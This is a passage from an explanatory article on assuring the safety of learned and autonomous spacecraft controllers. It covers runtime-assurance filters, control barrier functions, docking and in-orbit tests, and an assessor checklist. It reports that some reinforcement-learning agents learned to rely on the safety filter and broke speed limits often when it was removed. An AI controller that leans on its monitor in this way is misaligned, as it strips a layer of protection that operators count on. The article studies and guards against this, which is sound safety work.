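Starlink's record is also weak evidence that the maneuvers work, because most of the passes would have been harmless without them. If the average collision probability before each maneuver was one in a million, a fleet that ignored every warning would still have had about an 81% chance of avoiding a collision. The 22 passes in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended are more informative, and they give an upper bound on the failure rate of about one per 6,600 maneuvers.

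Both bounds assume that the trials are independent, but the filing shows that they are not. Five of the 22 failures involved RBSP A, a poorly tracked spacecraft with long booms and an elongated orbit. The Kinetica launch and the Space-Track outage account for three each, so half of the failures came from three sources.

A rough correction for this divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials that share the same conditions and ρ is the correlation between them. If each day's 1,138 maneuvers form one group with a correlation of only 0.01, the 207,152 maneuvers are worth about 16,700 independent ones, and the bound on the collision rate rises to 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Software updates weaken the evidence further, since a clean record for the old version doesn't rule out a fault introduced by the new one.

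### What simulation can add

If each simulated trial takes a second, a thousand computers can run ten million trials in less than three hours. Engineers can also make simulated sensors and thrusters fail, and run more trials in rare conditions. Suppose that one pass in 1,000 happens during a severe solar storm. After 100,000 simulated storm passes without a failure, the bound on the failure rate during storms is 3 × 10⁻⁵, so storms add at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ to the overall failure rate. Ordinary testing would need 100 million passes to include that many storm passes.

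However, simulation is a poor way to prove that no failures remain, even though it is a good way to find them. The probability of a real failure can be as high as the failure rate in the simulator plus the chance of meeting a fatal condition that the simulator leaves out. If that chance is 10⁻⁴, no amount of simulation can bring that sum below 10⁻⁴. For example, DART's team could have run its simulator a million times without discovering the navigation fault, because the simulator gave the spacecraft perfect velocity readings.

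### Proving a small filter instead of the whole controller

Engineers can avoid much of this problem by adding a safety filter, a simple program that overrides any command from the main controller that would lead to an unsafe state. They then try to prove that the filter works, so they don't have to prove the same thing about a neural network with thousands of parameters.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 above Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from more than 5,200 m to less than 2,400 m in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 900 m above the ground. The main controller here was a person, but a filter like this can override a learned program in the same way.

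In the simplest design, the main controller proposes a command and a monitor predicts the state it would lead to. If that state is safe, the command goes to the thrusters unchanged; otherwise, a backup controller takes over. The safety proof covers only the monitor and the backup, so it gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it each time they retrain the controller. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers who use such a filter still need some confidence in the main controller.

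The filter has to keep the system in a safe set, a group of collision-free states from each of which at least one available command leads to another state in the group. A system that starts in the set can then stay there forever. Checking only for collisions isn't enough, because a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time.

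For a spacecraft approaching a target in a straight line, the safe set follows from the stopping distance. If d is the distance left, v the closing speed and a the strongest available braking, the spacecraft can stop in time if

v² ≤ 2ad

With braking of 0.01 m/s² and 100 m to go, the filter has to cap the speed at about 1.4 m/s. The cap falls to 0.7 m/s at 25 m and 0.14 m/s at 1 m.

This formula ignores orbital motion. In a 95-minute orbit, a chaser moving at 1.4 m/s has a sideways acceleration of about 0.003 m/s², nearly a third of its braking deceleration, so a real filter would use the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations.

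### Control barrier functions

A filter that waits until the last moment and then brakes at full strength can wear out the thrusters and disturb other equipment. A control barrier function allows the filter to act earlier and more gently. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In its simplest form, the filter accepts a command only if

dh/dt + κh ≥ 0

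where κ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Well inside the safe set, h is large and can fall quickly. Near the edge it can fall only slowly, and at the edge it can't fall at all.

For the straight-line approach, h is 2ad − v². If u is the commanded acceleration toward the target, then dh/dt = −2v(a + u), and the condition becomes

u ≤ κh/(2v) − a

The table shows the result at 100 m from the target, with κ set to 0.05 per second.

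| Closing speed | h | What the filter accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1.0 | Any command |
| 1.2 m/s | 0.56 | Acceleration up to 0.002 m/s² |
| 1.3 m/s | 0.31 | Braking of at least 0.004 m/s² |
| 1.41 m/s | About 0 | Full braking |

If the main controller's command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest command that meets it. A smaller κ makes the filter intervene earlier, which is gentler but slows the approach.

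### Four filters for docking

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) tested filters in a simulated approach. A 12 kg chaser started 9.85 km from its target, under a controller that ignored all safety limits. The filters had to keep the chaser's speed below 0.2 m/s plus 0.0041 m/s for every metre between it and the target, and below 10 m/s along each axis.

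Two filters used a formula for the safe set that the designers had worked out in advance. The other two simulated the backup controller's path during the flight and checked that it stayed within the limits. One filter of each kind switched between controllers, and the other used barrier constraints to adjust the command.

| Safe set | How the filter intervenes | Relative computing time | Behavior |
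|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Switches | 1 | Held the chaser at the limit |
| Formula | Adjusts | 3.25 | Slowed it before it reached the limit |
| Simulated path | Switches | 11.3 | Switched rapidly back and forth |
| Simulated path | Adjusts | 13.3 | Looked the same as the formula-based adjusting filter |

All four kept the chaser within the limits. Dunlap and colleagues recommend using a formula where designers can find one, but formulas are harder to find for more complex systems.

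Safety required more than extra computing time, but the researchers did not report how much longer docking took or how much more propellant it used. The speed limit probably slowed the chaser more than the choice of filter did. At 100 m, the limit was 0.61 m/s, although the chaser's thrusters could have stopped it from about 4 m/s.

The simulation used the same equations as the filters, and the spacecraft's exact position was always available. The experiment therefore shows that the filters work when their assumptions hold, but not how they would perform with a bad sensor or a weak thruster.

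### Agents that come to rely on the filter

A filter can also keep an agent within the safety limits while it explores and learns. But the agent may then learn to fly too fast and rely on the filter to brake. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents in simulation to see how often this happens. The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. After training, each agent attempted its task 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

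The table gives success rates for two-dimensional docking with one of the learning algorithms. All the filters listed switch to a backup controller, and each figure is an average over ten agents. Some agents lost a little reward whenever the filter intervened.

| Filter during training | Penalty | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated path | None | 92% | 34% |
| Simulated path | For each intervention | 73% | 46% |
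| Formula | None | 85% | 83% |
| Formula | For each intervention | 88% | 89% |
| None | For breaking a limit | 67% | 68% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" come to depend on the filter. Within the same setup, whether an agent became dependent varied with the random numbers used in training. The penalty made dependence less likely but did not prevent it in two-dimensional docking with the simulated-path filter.

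Success rates can hide the problem. The agents in the third row docked almost as often without the filter as with it, but without it they broke a speed limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average attempt. With the penalty, the average was about one step per attempt.

If the controller depends on the filter, the system loses a layer of protection. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous mistake in one approach out of 1,000, and the filter misses one mistake out of 1,000. If these failures are independent, a collision should happen about once in a million approaches. But if the controller counts on the filter to brake every time, the risk rises to about one in 1,000.

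In all their experiments, agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for breaking limits were among the best. Training this way is a good option in a simulator, where breaking a limit does no harm. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes a case where keeping the filter during training helped. Its agents chose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. When the researchers removed the filter from training, the agents had to act 1.27 to 1.84 times as often, and shaping the reward did not make up the difference. An operator who plans to keep the filter on in flight may therefore do better by training with it, as long as someone also tests the agent with the filter off.

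### Learned controllers in space

The US Naval Research Laboratory tested a learned controller on the International Space Station on 27 May 2025. The controller flew Astrobee, a cube-shaped NASA robot about 30 cm wide that moves around inside the station using electric fans. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), who describe the test in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer*, believe it was the first time reinforcement learning had controlled a free-flying robot in space.

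The team trained the controller entirely in simulation, with random goals and, in some experiments, random changes to the robot's mass. They rewarded it for getting closer to the goal position and orientation, and penalized it for moving fast. They then tested it in a second simulator and on a granite table where the robot floated on air.

In about seven minutes on the station, the robot attempted eight maneuvers, including undocking, turning and moving half a metre. The first attempt to redock failed. Onboard software detected that the position error was too large and switched to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot still. A person then ordered a second attempt, which succeeded even though the station had lost its link with the ground. The learned controller was less precise than the standard one but stayed within the limits for a successful maneuver.

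The switch worked the one time the robot needed it. Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause of the failure but suspect that the robot's position estimate was wrong. The standard controller, which serves as the backup, uses the same estimate, so a larger error could have made it fail too.

Five months later, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues in Germany tested a learned controller on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite orbiting at about 520 km (*LeLaR*, 2025). They had trained the controller in simulation to turn the satellite using reaction wheels. To prepare it for differences between the simulator and the real satellite, they varied the simulated satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15% and added sensor noise. After the first test, on 30 October 2025, they trained the controller for another billion simulated steps with tighter safety limits.

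A separate monitor, called the Safety Cage, ran alongside the controller and shut it down if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis or exceeded other limits, such as those on wheel speed. Each experiment could last at most 15 minutes. In the extra training, the agent lost reward for turning faster than 10 degrees per second, which encouraged it to stay well below the monitor's limit.

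Djebko and colleagues ran two sets of maneuvers and compared the learned controller with the satellite's standard one. A maneuver succeeded if the satellite stayed within one degree of the target on every axis for at least 15 seconds.

| Set of maneuvers | Learned controller | Standard controller |
|---|---|---|
| The same turn, repeated | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Different turns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The comparison is biased toward the learned controller because the engineers had hand-tuned the standard one for a mission whose strictest accuracy requirement was only 17 degrees, and they did not retune it for this test. The satellite also measured its turns with gyroscopes alone, so nobody could check the results against an outside reference.

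In flight, the wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting, a delay the simulator did not include. In the repeated turns, the satellite took an average of 66 seconds to settle, compared with 34 seconds in simulation. The controller tolerated the delay, but 20 seconds without a response could be fatal in the last metres of a docking.

The Safety Cage never had to intervene, so the flights did not test it. The paper describes 16 maneuvers in detail. Even if these were independent, they would be enough to conclude only that the controller would break a limit in fewer than about 17% of maneuvers. Both teams sensibly began where mistakes were easy to undo. Astrobee can stop in mid-air, and InnoCube can lose control of its orientation without running out of power because it has solar panels on all four long sides.

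### When a filter fails

A proof about a filter depends on the data the filter receives. Suppose the filter in the straight-line example reads a distance of 100 m when the target is only 70 m away. It will accept a speed of 1.4 m/s, and even with full braking, the chaser will hit the target at about 0.8 m/s. If the distance is correct but the thrusters are 20% weaker than the filter assumes, the chaser will hit at about 0.6 m/s.

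A designer can allow for both errors by assuming the weakest plausible braking and the shortest plausible distance. This lowers the cap at 100 m from 1.4 to about 1.06 m/s. The proof holds as long as the real errors stay within those bounds, but an error like DART's, which put the target 130 m away at the moment of contact, would still invalidate it.

The definition of safety can be wrong too. The docking filters limited only the chaser's speed, so they would have let it drift into a solar panel at 0.2 m/s or fire its thrusters at the target. Safety is harder to define for a conjunction because the satellite has only a range of possible positions for the other object. A filter can keep the computed collision probability below a threshold, but it can't guarantee a miss.

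Two filters can conflict even if engineers have proved that each one works by itself. Near the target, one filter may require hard braking while another forbids firing thrusters toward the target because the exhaust could damage it, so no command would satisfy both. Engineers have to prove that a safe command always exists under all the rules together, or decide in advance which rule takes priority. In one of the filters Dunlap and colleagues tested, for example, the distance-based speed limit took priority over the limit on each axis.

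The backup can also be unsafe. InnoCube's backup was to stop sending commands, which would be the wrong response for a satellite on a collision course. The docking filters that simulated the backup's path were meant to lead the chaser to a parking orbit around the target, where it could stay without using fuel. But they checked only the first five seconds of that path, while one trip around the orbit takes about 102 minutes. The chaser also needs working thrusters to get there, and the equations leave out air drag.

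A filter that intervenes too often is also dangerous, because people may switch it off. One F-16 pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to disable the collision-avoidance system. Its designers therefore measured how late pilots would pull up, and set the system to act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. A satellite operator must similarly choose between wasting propellant and accepting a smaller safety margin.

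### What an assessor should ask to see

Before an autonomous controller gets authority over an action that nobody can undo, an assessor should ask for:

- The failure rate the operator claims, with the number of trials behind it. The operator should group trials that share a cause or software version, and list near misses as well as failures.
- A list of what the simulator leaves out, and a comparison of its predictions with real flights.
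- The proof for the filter, with every assumption about braking, delays and navigation errors written as a number. Tests should show that the program on the spacecraft matches the one in the proof.
- Evidence that the filter has its own source of data. Engineers should test it with sensors that give believable but wrong readings, as well as with sensors that stop working.
- Results with the filter switched off, and a count of how often it intervenes in normal operation. A rising count may mean that the controller has come to depend on it or that conditions have changed.
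- The full path of every backup maneuver, including where it ends, how much propellant it needs and how long it stays clear of other objects. The operator should also have carried it out in flight, at a safe distance.
- A rule for what happens when two safety limits conflict, and a test of that case.
- The names of those who can change the filter's limits or turn it off, and a log of each time they do. InnoCube's operators, for example, could change its limits by radio.
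- A plan for expanding the controller's authority in stages, starting where mistakes are reversible. It should state in advance which events will make the operator stop, including any intervention that engineers can't explain.
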